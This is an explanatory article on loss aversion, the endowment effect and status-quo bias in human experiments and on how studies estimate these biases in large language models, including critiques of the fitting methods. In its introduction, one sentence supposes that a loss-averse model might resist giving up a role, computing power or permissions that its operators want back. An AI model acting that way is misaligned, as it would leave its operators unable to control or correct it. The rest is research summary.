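# Loss aversion, endowment effects and status-quo bias in large language models

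## The three effects and how they are measured in people

Loss aversion, the endowment effect and status-quo bias are three related patterns in how people choose. Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. The endowment effect means valuing a thing more because one owns it. Status-quo bias means preferring an option because it is the current state of affairs. Psychologists and economists described all three between the late 1970s and the early 1990s. They became standard material in behavioural economics, which studies how people's choices depart from those of an ideally rational agent.

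In the 2020s researchers began to give the same tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn how to continue or answer a piece of writing from very large amounts of text. People wrote most of that text, so the models may have picked up human habits of choice from it. Companies now let models trade, negotiate and run software, and a model that weighed losses heavily might resist giving up a role, computing power or permissions that its operators wanted back. A model's answers about imaginary coin tosses may not predict such behaviour, and it is hard to judge whether they do without knowing what the tests measure in people.

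### The coin toss and the value function

Suppose you win $100 if a fair coin lands heads and lose $100 if it lands tails. The expected value of this bet (each outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up) is zero. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who introduced the idea of loss aversion, wrote in 1979 that most people find such bets "distinctly unattractive". Many people even refuse bets that favour them. An even chance of winning $20 or losing $15 pays $2.50 on average, yet it often feels like a bad deal (*Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion*, Undark, 2021).

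Kahneman and Tversky explained this with prospect theory, their account of risky choice. In prospect theory people do not value outcomes as final amounts of wealth. They value them as gains or losses from a reference point, which is often simply what they have now. The usual form of the value function has two branches:

v(x) = x^α for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses (x < 0)

Here x is the amount won or lost. The loss-aversion coefficient, λ, is the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain. At λ = 1 the two count equally, and below 1 gains count for more, which researchers call loss tolerance or gain seeking. When the exponents α and β are below 1, each further dollar matters less than the one before, which makes people cautious when they choose among gains and willing to gamble when they choose among losses. This willingness to gamble does not require loss aversion, which is easy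 to miss when a study reports only that people "treat losses differently".

The best-known estimates, a median λ of 2.25 and 0.88 for both exponents, come from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 paper. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) note in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* that the participants were 25 graduate students from elite universities on the American west coast, who answered questions about lotteries over three sessions, and that no money depended on their choices. Economists still use 2.25 in simulations of financial markets.

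Suppose someone with λ = 2.25, for whom value is otherwise linear (α = β = 1), is offered a fair coin toss that could lose them $100. The possible loss has a weight of 0.5 × 2.25 × 100 = 112.5, and a possible gain of G dollars has a weight of 0.5 × G, so the bet is worth taking only if G is above $225. With both exponents back at 0.88, the threshold rises to about $251, because G^0.88 must exceed 2.25 × 100^0.88.

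To measure λ, the experimenter varies the gain or the loss until the person is indifferent between playing and not playing. Under the straight-line assumption, λ is the gain divided by the loss at that point. The bet must mix a gain with a loss, because in a choice between two pure losses λ multiplies both sides and cancels out. Someone who refuses a mixed bet may just dislike risk, so careful studies add gambles with gains only and estimate the curvature separately. Full prospect theory also replaces probabilities with subjective decision weights, and any difference between the weights on a 50% gain and a 50% loss biases the estimate of λ unless the model accounts for it. If α and β differ, λ also depends on the unit of money, so an estimate in cents will not match one in dollars.

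### The mugs

The standard demonstration of the endowment effect uses coffee mugs. In *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991) describe running it with economics students at Cornell University. The experimenters first told each student the cash value of a token, and the students then traded tokens at prices and volumes that almost exactly matched the predictions of supply and demand. Every second student then received a mug that sold for $6 at the campus bookstore, and four more markets followed under nearly the same rules.

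People had received the mugs at random, so about half of the 22 mugs should have been traded, moving from people who valued them less to people who valued them more. The four markets produced 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades. The median owner would not sell for less than $5.25, while the most the median buyer would pay was between $2.25 and $2.75. Economists call the least a person would accept to give something up the selling price, or willingness to accept (WTA), and the most a person would pay to get it the buying price, or willingness to pay (WTP). In repeated runs, WTA was about twice WTP.

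This gap could arise because owners are reluctant to sell or because buyers are reluctant to spend. A further experiment, with 77 students at Simon Fraser University in Canada, separated the two explanations by adding a third group. Sellers owned a mug and stated the prices at which they would sell it. Buyers stated the prices at which they would buy one. Choosers owned no mug and picked, at each price, between receiving a mug and receiving the money. The median prices were $7.12 for sellers, $2.87 for buyers and $3.12 for choosers. Sellers and choosers faced the same material decision, since both would leave with either a mug or cash. Sellers still wanted more than twice as much, so most of the gap came from owners' reluctance to sell.

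People do not seem to find an object more attractive because they own it. Kahneman and colleagues cite an experiment by Loewenstein and Kahneman in which half of a class of 63 received pens. Later, 56% of the pen owners preferred the pen to two chocolate bars, against 24% of the others. The owners had not rated the pen as more attractive than the others had, and their reluctance to part with it appeared only when they had to give it up.

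### The inheritance questionnaire

*Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) introduced status-quo bias through a questionnaire of short decision problems, given to 486 students, most of them in business school. In one problem, the student inherits money from a great-uncle and chooses between a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Some students read a neutral version, in which the inheritance was cash. Others read that the great-uncle had already invested a significant portion of it in one of the four options, and that taxes and commissions on any change were insignificant. Each student saw only one version of a question, so nobody could notice the manipulation by comparing versions.

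In the neutral version, 32% chose municipal bonds. The share rose to 47% when the bonds were the existing investment and fell to 21% when something else was. In the four-way version, the corresponding shares for the moderate-risk company were 32%, 39% and 29%, differences too small to count for much. Over all the questions, the statistical test distinguished the current option from its rivals in 31 of 54 cases, at a lenient 10% threshold. The pooled data fit a simple rule in which, if a share N of people pick an option when nothing is current, about 0.17 + 0.83N pick it when it is the status quo and about 0.83N when something else is. Being the status quo therefore helps less popular options more, raising one with 10% support in a neutral setting to about 25% and one with 60% to about 67%.

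Another question measured the bias in money. The students imagined running a consulting firm. One group stated what rent increase they would accept to move from an older building to a newer, better-located one, and the other stated what rent reduction they would need to move from the newer building to the older one. In both cases the new landlord would pay the moving expenses. Expressed on the same base, the first group valued the better building at 10.1% of rent on average and the second at 22.4%. This difference closely resembles the gap between buying and selling prices.

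The finding has been replicated reasonably well. In *Revisiting status quo bias*, Xiao and colleagues repeated four of the scenarios in two preregistered experiments with a little over 600 American online workers. They found strong support in three: a budget allocation, the investment problem and a choice between academic jobs. They did not find strong support in the fourth, about the colour of a car. In *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making*, Pilli and Nallur (2025) had a chatbot present the three successful scenarios to people. After a simple preliminary task, the results agreed with earlier work in two of them.

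The default effect, which is closely related to status-quo bias, means choosing an option more often because someone has preselected it. A default is what a person gets by doing nothing. It is often also the status quo, meaning what the person already has, but a new customer with no history can still face a default. Around 1990, New Jersey offered drivers cheap car insurance with a limited right to sue and let them pay extra for the full right. Pennsylvania made the more expensive policy, with the full right, the default and let drivers switch to the cheaper one. Kahneman and colleagues report a survey that presented each scheme to a different group of people, in which 23% bought the full right under the New Jersey scheme and 53% kept it under the Pennsylvania scheme.

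### One cause or several

Kahneman and colleagues argued that loss aversion explains these results. A seller's reference point includes the mug, so parting with it is a loss. A chooser's reference point includes neither mug nor money, so both are gains. If a mug is worth m dollars as a gain, a chooser should want m for it and a seller λm. In the Simon Fraser data, the ratio of the sellers' price to the choosers' price, $7.12 to $3.12, is about 2.3, close to the 2.25 from the lottery questions. The match is weak evidence, because the figures come from different people doing different tasks, and the theory doesn't require mugs and cash to share one λ. If buyers had felt the money they spent as a loss at the same rate, they should have offered about $1.40. They offered $2.87, nearly as much as the choosers, which fits the article's suggestion that people do not count ordinary spending as a loss.

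Status-quo bias follows by the same reasoning. Two jobs might be equally good overall, but one pays better and the other has a shorter commute. Someone in the better-paid job sees switching as losing pay and gaining time, while someone in the other job sees it as losing time and gaining pay. If losses weigh more than gains, both stay where they are.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser concluded that status-quo bias is consistent with loss aversion but does not depend on it. Several of their questions, including those on budget allocation and car colours, contained nothing that respondents could see as a gain or a loss, yet respondents still chose an option more often when it was the current one. The replication reproduced the budget result but weakened the evidence from the car colours.

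Several other mechanisms could produce the same choices. Changing jobs, suppliers or computer systems takes money and effort, and a person who stays put to avoid spending them is not biased. In their questionnaire, Samuelson and Zeckhauser tried to exclude this explanation by stating that the expense and effort were insignificant or by choosing problems that involved neither, but this works only if respondents accepted the problems as described. People may also treat a current option or a default as advice, since somebody presumably chose it for a reason. Samuelson and Zeckhauser conceded that this reading was plausible for their budget question, where respondents had little other information, and for a question about expanding an old prison.

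Inaction is another possible explanation. People tend to regret a bad result more when they acted than when they left things alone, so doing nothing is a way to avoid regret. Undark traces David Gal's doubts about loss aversion to a mug experiment he ran as a graduate student in 2003. He got the usual result and came to attribute it to inertia, meaning that people don't trade without a good reason. It is hard to distinguish inertia from loss aversion in the classic experiments, because keeping the mug also means doing nothing. An experiment can separate the two only if keeping the mug takes as much action as exchanging it.

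Another possible explanation for the mug prices is that participants misunderstand the task. People benefit from asking high and bidding low in ordinary bargaining, and they may carry the habit into an experiment where it doesn't help them. Knez, Smith and Williams raised this objection in 1985, and two years later Coursey, Hovis and Schultze reported that the gap between asking and bidding prices shrank as people gained experience in a market. The token markets at Cornell were meant to answer the objection, since students who haggled out of habit should have haggled over tokens too, and they did not. This is good evidence against the objection, but it doesn't settle the question, because the tokens had a stated value and the mugs did not. People unsure what a mug is worth could still fall back on their bargaining habits.

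In 2005 Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler trained participants in the pricing procedure, gave them paid practice rounds and kept their answers anonymous, and the gap between buying and selling prices for mugs disappeared. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden repeated the procedure in 2011 and also found no gap for mugs, but they did find a persistent one for lotteries. In their 2013 review, *The Endowment Effect*, Ericson and Fuster called the effect one of the best-known findings in behavioural economics but reported that recent work had questioned its robustness. Better instructions seem to reduce the gap in some settings, and the gap alone seems to be weak evidence of loss aversion.

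### How loss averse are people?

Claiming that a language model is "as loss averse as a human" requires a human figure for comparison, and researchers do not agree on one. The largest synthesis, *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024), gathered 607 estimates from 150 articles published between 1992 and 2017. It puts the mean λ at 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. The estimates come from sources including laboratory experiments, stock prices, travel surveys and television game shows. Studies that only compared buying and selling prices were excluded because most were not designed to estimate λ, so the average of about 2 mostly describes risky choices. The median in the 2021 working paper was lower, at 1.69, because some very high estimates pull up the mean.

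Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2024) estimated a loss-aversion coefficient of 1.31. They used only published experiments on lotteries mixing gains and losses for which raw data were available, which yielded 19 datasets from 17 articles. They refitted one version of prospect theory to all of them instead of averaging the published estimates. The lower end of their interval was about 1.1, and only six of the datasets showed significant loss aversion on their own. Yechiam and Zeif (2025) reanalyzed Brown's data, selecting studies in which the possible gains and losses were equal in size and the lotteries were not presented in sorted order. The mean was 1.07, not significantly different from 1, the value at which gains and losses weigh equally. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026), which later gave all three meta-analyses to language models, presents the three figures together.

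The size and order of the lotteries matter, perhaps because people judge each amount by its rank among the amounts they have recently seen. Many experiments offer gains up to $40 but losses only up to $20, so a $20 loss is the worst on the list while a $20 gain is middling. In 2015 Walasek and Stewart showed that changing the ranges could make the estimated loss aversion vanish or even reverse, and *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains* defends that result. If they are right, the design of the questionnaires produces part of the λ reported in the literature. Yechiam (2018) argues that researchers over-interpreted much of the evidence available in 1979.

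The experiments in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* found significant loss aversion for small stakes as well as large ones, with a λ between 1.25 and 1.45. That λ is well below 2.25, but the finding is hard to reconcile with the claim that small losses produce no aversion. By contrast, in *The effect of gain and loss framing on cheating*, Zeif and Yechiam (2025) let 400 online workers bet a bonus, typically around half a dollar, on an even chance of winning or losing that amount, and 80% took the bet. The stakes were very small, though, and people may gamble more freely with a bonus they have only just received.

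Results depend on who is tested at least as much as on the method. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) offered people a coin toss that would win $10 or lose $12, a bet that loses $1 on average. In a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, 60% accepted it, compared with 28% of 437 University of Pittsburgh undergraduates. The 87 economists who tried to predict the results were nearly right about the students but guessed 30% for the public. A general taste for gambling does not explain the public's result, since only 39% of the representative sample preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a sure $5.90.

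Chapman and colleagues used a longer procedure that picks each question based on earlier answers. They classed about half of American adults as loss tolerant, and found loss aversion more common among people who scored high on cognitive tests. They also noticed that some earlier studies, including a much-cited survey of the general population, could hardly identify people who would accept a losing bet. That survey offered 56 lotteries, none with a negative expected value.

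How loss averse a model appears depends on which human estimate it is compared with. A model with λ = 1.3 would look mildly loss averse compared with Brown's average, ordinary compared with Walasek's, and more loss averse than people compared with the figure from Yechiam and Zeif. It would also be more cautious than about half the American public. The most often quoted figure, 2.25, is the worst benchmark because it comes from 25 students and is above the upper end of the interval in the largest meta-analysis.

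### Running the experiment on a language model

To test a model, a researcher types in the coin toss, the mug or the inheritance as text and records the reply. The researcher repeats this many times to get something like a sample of participants. Yechiam and Tarabeih, for example, opened 100 sessions for each version of a question with OpenAI's GPT-4o and with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and treated each session as one participant. No session had access to any other. Answers to the same question can differ because these models normally draw each word at random from a set of likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how varied the draws are.

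Sessions with a language model are only loosely analogous to human participants. A hundred sessions all sample the same trained model, so they are more like one person answering the same question a hundred times, with no memory of earlier answers, than a hundred people with different histories. The spread among the answers reflects random sampling and is little help in predicting how a different model, or the same model given a reworded question, would respond. This is true even when thousands of sessions produce a very small p-value.

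The money is imaginary as well, but some of the human research also used no real money. Samuelson and Zeckhauser did not pay their students, and the 1992 estimates came from unpaid choices. In the mug experiments, however, the Cornell students had a real mug in front of them and could take it home, while a model is only told in the prompt that it owns one.

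## Loss aversion in choices between lotteries

A model offered a bet on a coin toss replies with little more than "accept" or "reject", so researchers must infer λ from many replies. Some look for the loss at which the model stops accepting. Others fit a curve to its acceptances, or fit all the parameters of prospect theory at once. These methods can give different values of λ for the same replies. They also fail when a model refuses every bet or ignores the amounts, both of which researchers have seen language models do.

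### Finding the threshold

Yechiam and Tarabeih used the simplest method. They offered GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct a series of coin tosses that always won $6 on one side and lost a growing amount on the other, starting at $2. If a model accepts the toss with a $4 loss and rejects the one with a $5 loss, its threshold lies somewhere in between. With straight-line values, λ is the gain divided by the loss at the threshold, so it lies between 6/5 and 6/4. The estimate is the average of the two:

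λ = (6/5 + 6/4) / 2 = 1.35

This calculation works even when a model gives the same answer every time, but it is coarse because a single session can only receive one of a few fixed scores. For example, a switch between $3 and $4 gives a score of 1.75, a switch between $5 and $6 gives 1.10, and a switch between $6 and $7 gives 0.93.

The gaps matter most near λ = 1. An agent that only maximises expected value accepts the $5 loss, rejects the $7 loss and is indifferent at $6, where the bet breaks even on average. It scores 1.10 if it rejects the break-even bet and 0.93 if it accepts it. GPT-4o averaged 1.09 when it was given no text about human behaviour beforehand. Yechiam and Tarabeih describe this as a very minor loss-aversion bias, but an agent with no loss aversion would score almost the same if it rejected the break-even bet.

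The method also needs a single switching point. If a model rejects every bet, a researcher can conclude only that λ is above 3, because the model refused to risk $2 to win $6. A model that accepts a $5 loss but refuses a $3 loss has no threshold. And because the method uses only mixed bets and assumes no curvature in utility, it counts every kind of caution as loss aversion.

### Fitting an acceptance curve

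Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, varied the gain as well as the loss. They used every combination of whole-dollar gains and losses from $5 to $14, which makes 100 coin tosses, and presented them in several wordings. They then fitted this equation to the replies:

P(accept) = σ(β₀ + β_G·G + β_L·L)

P(accept) is the probability that the model accepts, G is the gain and L is the size of the loss. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), turns any number into a probability: zero becomes 50%, and large positive numbers approach 100%. The coefficient β_G measures how much each extra dollar of gain raises acceptance, and β_L, which is normally negative, measures how much each extra dollar of loss lowers it. (Neither has anything to do with the exponent β in the value function.) The loss-aversion coefficient is their ratio:

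λ = −β_L / β_G

For example, if β_G = 0.8 and β_L = −1.2, an extra $1.50 of possible gain offsets each extra dollar of possible loss, so λ is 1.5.

The intercept β₀ captures a general willingness or reluctance to gamble, whatever the amounts. A model with β_G = 1, β_L = −1 and β₀ = −3 has a λ of 1, but the possible gain must exceed the possible loss by $3 before the model is as likely to play as not. The gain must therefore be $8 for a $5 loss and $17 for a $14 loss, from which the threshold method would give a λ of about 1.6 and 1.2 respectively. Tak and colleagues call this flat premium an entry fee and treat it as a sign of greater sensitivity to losses, although it doesn't change λ.

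λ is also hard to estimate when a model's choices are almost deterministic. If a model accepts whenever the gain exceeds the loss and refuses otherwise, the logistic curve can fit its replies perfectly by becoming steeper without limit. Many straight lines then separate the acceptances from the refusals equally well. On the $5 to $14 grid, their slopes run from about 0.89 to 1.13, so the reported λ depends partly on the software. That error is small, but if a model refuses every gamble, λ can't be estimated at all. For such cases, Tak and colleagues drew a stand-in line with a slope 5% above the largest gain-to-loss ratio that the model had refused. The largest ratio on their grid is 14/5, or 2.8, so every model that refuses everything gets a slope of 2.94, a value determined entirely by the grid.

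Some models barely respond to the amounts. In a related task, Tak and colleagues offered a choice between an urn with known odds and an urn with unknown odds. Olmo3-7B-Instruct, an open model, appeared neutral between the two, but it was mostly following the order in which the prompt listed them. In a coin-toss test with shuffled options, a model like this would accept about half the bets regardless of the stakes, so both slopes would be close to zero and their ratio would be meaningless. If the order never changed, the same behavior would look like a strong preference for or against gambling.

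### Fitting all of prospect theory

The most ambitious method estimates λ together with the exponents of the value function and a weighting function for probabilities. Most of the studies below take the weighting function from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 paper:

w(p) = p^φ / (p^φ + (1 − p)^φ)^(1/φ)

When φ = 1, the weight equals the probability. When φ is below 1, the weight is higher than the probability for small probabilities and lower for large ones. The value of a lottery is the sum of w(p)·v(x) over its outcomes. The fitted parameters are those that best reproduce the model's answers.

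Researchers measure a model's preferences between lotteries in several ways. Some collect certainty equivalents, the sure amounts the model values as much as the lotteries. Others show an ordered list of paired lotteries and record where the model switches from one column to the other. Still others ask for one choice at a time, repeat the question many times, and relate how often the model picks each lottery to the difference in value between them.

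As in the human experiments, λ cancels out of certainty equivalents when every outcome is a loss. In repeated choices it does not disappear, but it becomes impossible to distinguish from choice noise. To see why, add a parameter τ for how consistently the model follows its own valuations:

P(choose A) = σ(τ·[value of A − value of B])

Suppose a model chooses between A, a certain loss of $40, and B, an even chance of losing $100 or nothing, and that value is linear in money and probabilities are not distorted. A is worth −40λ and B is worth −50λ, so the probability of choosing A is σ(10τλ). A model with λ = 2 and τ = 0.1 chooses A 88% of the time, and so does a model with λ = 1 and τ = 0.2. Asking more pure-loss questions cannot separate λ from τ, because the answers depend only on their product. A researcher who fixes τ at 1 will still get a value for λ, but it will partly or wholly measure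 how consistently the model chooses. Lotteries that mix gains and losses can separate the two, because λ then multiplies only the losses.

Fitting prospect theory to a set of choices produces parameter estimates even when the theory does not describe those choices at all. A reader needs a measure of fit to notice this, and also needs to check whether any estimate sits at the edge of the range the researchers allowed.

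### The estimates from 2024

*Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) was among the earliest studies to report λ for several models. It tested OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro 300 times each, using lists of lottery choices adapted from ones that the economists Tomomi Tanaka, Colin Camerer and Quang Nguyen had designed for research in Vietnam. The models' choices on two lists that contained only gains determined the curvature and the probability weighting. Their choices on a third list, with seven pairs of coin tosses that mixed gains and losses, determined λ.

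In the first row of the third list, option A wins $12 or loses $2, and option B wins $15 or loses $10. Further down, A's possible gain shrinks and B's possible loss shrinks, so B becomes more attractive. The model replied with the number of the last row in which it would choose A. With straight-line values, the two options are equally good when

λ = (gain in B − gain in A) / (loss in B − loss in A)

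This gives 3/8 (0.375) for the first row and 13/8 (1.625) for the second, so a model that switches to B after the first row has a λ between those two values. Someone who weighs gains twice as heavily as losses, someone who weighs them equally and someone with a λ of 1.5 would all give the same answer. The intervals are even wider at the cautious end. The researchers used the midpoint of each interval as the estimate.

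The average λ was 1.48 for GPT-4 Turbo, 2.33 for Gemini 1.0 Pro and 6.32 for Claude 3 Opus, compared with 3.47 in the human sample. Claude's figure is much less precise than it looks. Its highest single estimate was 9.16, which any session received if it switched at the last permitted row. The fitted curvature implies that this estimate is the midpoint of an interval from about 4.8 to 13.5. The prompt also required the model to switch somewhere, so a model could not report that it preferred option A in every row or that it had no consistent preference. Claude 3 Opus did choose more cautiously than the other two models on this list, but the estimate that it weighs losses six times as heavily as gains depends largely on the midpoint of a wide interval.

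When Jia and colleagues asked the models to consider how a person of a certain age, sex, education, marital status and place of residence would decide, Claude's λ fell sharply, to 2.60. It was 2.17 when the mix of these personas followed real population statistics. GPT-4 Turbo's λ stayed near 1.5, and Gemini's rose to between 2.7 and 2.9.

Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, took more care to check that the models understood the task. For each lottery, they listed seven sure amounts and asked the model to accept or reject each one. A model passed the competence test if at least 80% of its answers were consistent, meaning it did not accept one sure amount while refusing a better one. Of nine models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed. They sampled each of the 56 lotteries 100 times and concluded that both models were less loss averse than people, using the 1992 estimates as the human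 standard. The fitted parameters reproduced GPT-4's answers (R² = 0.99) slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo's (0.92), and GPT-4 Turbo was less reliable when it evaluated losses.

The prompt weakens this conclusion because it stated the expected value of each lottery, which invites a model to use it. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025), by researchers at the bank NatWest and University College London, also questions whether the lotteries could reveal λ at all. It suggests that Ross and colleagues used the 56 lotteries from the 1992 paper, none of which mixes gains with losses. This would explain why their estimate of λ was so much less precise than those of their other parameters, but it remains a conjecture because Ross and colleagues describe their lotteries as including mixed ones. Newer models have long since replaced all the models in both 2024 studies, so the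 results matter mainly as history and as a lesson in method.

### GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 and the question of fit

The NatWest and UCL researchers asked GPT-4o directly for certainty equivalents. They told it to think step by step and give the "least positive" or "most negative" amount it would accept instead of the gamble. To estimate λ, they used mixed lotteries from choices13k, a large collection of risky choice problems that contains no human certainty equivalents for a model to have memorised.

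GPT-4o's λ was statistically indistinguishable from 1, which agrees with the 1.09 that Yechiam and Tarabeih later obtained from accept-or-reject questions. On lotteries with only gains or only losses, the model's answers almost matched the expected values. It seems to have been doing arithmetic, which is unsurprising given the instruction to think step by step.

The agreement holds only for the default prompt. When the researchers gave GPT-4o descriptions of personality traits at different strengths, λ fell as agreeableness, openness and extraversion rose (correlations of −0.68, −0.55 and −0.46) and increased with neuroticism (0.37). They had first tried the earlier method with lists of sure amounts, but with a personality prompt the model often accepted or rejected every amount on the list.

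*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) examines whether λ means anything for a given model. The researchers presented seven models with 35 pairs of lotteries, 256 times each, using the amounts from the original study in Vietnam. Seven of the pairs included losses. They told the five open models to answer immediately without reasoning, and allowed GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason but not to calculate expected values.

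They called a fit reliable if the average gap between predicted and actual choice shares was at most 0.20 and the pseudo-R², which measures the improvement over treating every choice as a coin flip, was at least 0.10.

| Model | λ | Average gap | Pseudo-R² | Reliable fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.010 | 0.332 | 0.092 | No |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0.570 | 0.155 | 0.132 | Yes |
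| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.116 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1.909 | 0.257 | 0.067 | No |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1.213 | 0.161 | 0.225 | Yes |
| GPT-5-Mini | 4.000 | 0.115 | 0.206 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.499 | 0.134 | 0.225 | Yes |

Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models fit prospect theory better but that their loss aversion remains unstable. Fit doesn't always improve with size, however, since the 14-billion-parameter Qwen fits worse than the 7-billion one. A model can also pass the tests without yielding a usable λ. Qwen2.5-7B passes with a λ of 0.010, which would mean that it gives losses almost no weight, and GPT-5-Mini passes with 4.000. Both values appear to be limits of the search range, so they show only that the best fit lay at or beyond the limit.

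Inconsistent choices can also look like risk aversion in this fit, because the equation fixes τ at 1 and so has no separate parameter for noise. If values were linear in dollars and two options differed in value by $10, the equation would predict that the model picks the better one more than 99.99% of the time. When a model chooses less consistently than this, the fitted exponent falls. Most of the reliable fits had exponents between 0.4 and 0.6, and some of that curvature may reflect inconsistency instead of risk aversion.

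In a second experiment, on the five open models, Wang and colleagues replaced numerical probabilities with words such as "highly likely", after measuring what probability each model attached to each word. For Qwen2.5-32B, λ was 1.21 before the rewording and between 0.95 and 2.01 after it, depending on which options they reworded. For Mistral-7B, it ranged from 0.01 to 2.26.

In one version, the researchers reworded only the safer option in the lotteries without losses. Mistral's λ, which measures its attitude to losses, fell from 0.57 to 0.01 even though the wording of every lottery with a possible loss was unchanged. This could be because the parameters were estimated jointly, so that a change in one shifts the others, or because the researchers left the history of earlier choices in the prompt.

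The largest apparent shift in loss aversion from a small change of prompt is in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* by Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025). They gave a compressed version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 56 lotteries with stakes from $20 to $200, ran each lottery 100 times, and fitted prospect theory to the certainty equivalents. The loss-aversion coefficient λ was 1.542 with a neutral prompt and 0.80 when they told the model to play as either Joseph or Kelly.

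They concluded that gender makes no difference in this task. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) similarly found that λ did not differ significantly by gender or age for either of two models. Having a persona at all appeared to make a more striking difference. The model was loss-averse without one, but appeared to weigh gains more heavily than losses when given any name.

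The estimates do not support such a simple explanation. The persona fits explain the answers to questions involving losses only modestly (R² of about 0.61). Their loss-side parameters are also suspiciously round and are identical for Joseph and Kelly (0.800 for λ, 0.600 for the exponent and 0.700 for the probability weighting). A parameter search that stopped at a preset limit or stayed at its starting values could produce this pattern.

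The neutral estimate has a different problem. Corazzini and colleagues interpret its λ of 1.542 as meaning that a gain must be about one and a half times the loss to offset it. But they also estimated different exponents for gains (1.062) and losses (0.932), so the required ratio depends on the stakes. With all the fitted values in the formula, it takes a gain of about $20 to offset a loss of $20 in an even gamble, about $83 to offset $100, and about $152 to offset $200. The ratio is about one and a half at stakes of about one dollar, far below any the model faced. Within the tested range, the fitted curve implies that the model is neutral at the smallest stakes and favours gambling at larger ones.

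### Reasoning models and the effect of fear

Tak and colleagues used the logistic method on their grid of coin tosses to compare models that reason before answering with models that answer directly. They could switch reasoning on and off in Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. With reasoning on and a neutral prompt, both the 4-billion-parameter and the 8-billion-parameter versions had a λ of about 1. These models accepted or refused bets roughly according to expected value, although the prompt did not tell them to maximise money.

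Several models without reasoning had a positive fitted β_L, meaning that a larger possible loss made them more likely to accept. Tak and colleagues interpreted this as a failure to understand the task. The formula for λ gives no meaningful value in these cases, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning removes loss aversion. The models are also small, and larger ones may behave differently without reasoning.

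The researchers then tried to induce fear in the models. Psychologists have found that fear from an unrelated source can make people more sensitive to losses in coin tosses like these, which gave the experiment a human result for comparison. In one condition, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a person experiencing fear and supplied statements expressing that fear. Qwen3-4B then rejected every gamble, including a coin toss to win $14 or lose $5, which is worth $4.50 on average, so the researchers could not estimate its λ.

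In the other condition, the researchers left the prompt unchanged and added a pattern associated with fear to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and writing a reply. The model then required an entry fee before it would risk any loss, and it generally became more sensitive to losses, but it still accepted bets with a large enough gain. These shifts were smaller and more graded, which is closer to the human pattern, but they were also less reliable. The two methods did not have the same effect in every model. In the reasoning version of Olmo3-7B, the fear prompt mainly raised the entry fee.

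The contrast was similar in the lotteries with only gains. A fear prompt almost eliminated gambling in Qwen3-4B, while an anger prompt made it gamble even when the sure amount was worth more than the gamble. Changing the model's activations moved its choices in the same directions but left them sensitive to expected value.

The universal rejection is closer to following an instruction to act afraid than to a sudden rise in loss aversion. In an example that Tak and colleagues give to illustrate the difference, the model works out that gambling has the higher expected value, then declines because the user wants it to show fear. Refusals made for this reason are a poor basis for estimating the model's λ.

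The distinction matters little for a deployed model, because it turns down the bets in either case. A system prompt that describes an anxious financial adviser could change a model's choices even if nobody intended to change its attitude to losses. Context also affected GPT-4o, whose λ rose from 1.09 to 1.79 when Yechiam and Tarabeih told it to answer using only the abstract of a paper reporting strong loss aversion.

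In people, λ is useful as a trait to the extent that it stays roughly the same across occasions. For these models, λ depends on the prompt as well as the model. Something more stable may still underlie it, since in the activation experiment the model kept weighing gains against losses while its overall caution shifted. The near-neutral results for GPT-4o and Qwen3 under default prompts are also reasonably consistent, so a researcher could fairly report a default λ for either model if they also report the prompt and method.

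### Why the estimates disagree

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is the best test case because two groups measured it independently. Wang and colleagues estimated a λ of 1.21 and Corazzini and colleagues estimated 1.54, but the study with the lower λ describes the more cautious model once the other parameters are included. With the exponent of 0.598 that Wang and colleagues estimated, the model would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if it could otherwise gain about $138. With the parameters from Corazzini and colleagues, it would need only about $83. Including the estimates with reworded probabilities and personas, the published values of λ for this model range from 0.80 to 2.01.

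The estimation method accounts for part of such gaps and can have a large effect. Jia and colleagues estimated a λ of 1.48 for GPT-4 Turbo, with an exponent of only about 0.40. At those average values, the model would risk $10 on a coin toss only if it could win about $27, so the threshold method would have given it a λ of about 2.7. Both calculations are valid, but the full fit attributes much of the caution to curvature, while the threshold method attributes all of it to loss aversion. Comparing a threshold estimate for one model with a full-fit estimate for another is therefore weak evidence of which is more loss-averse. A safer comparison would use the gain each model requires to risk the same loss.

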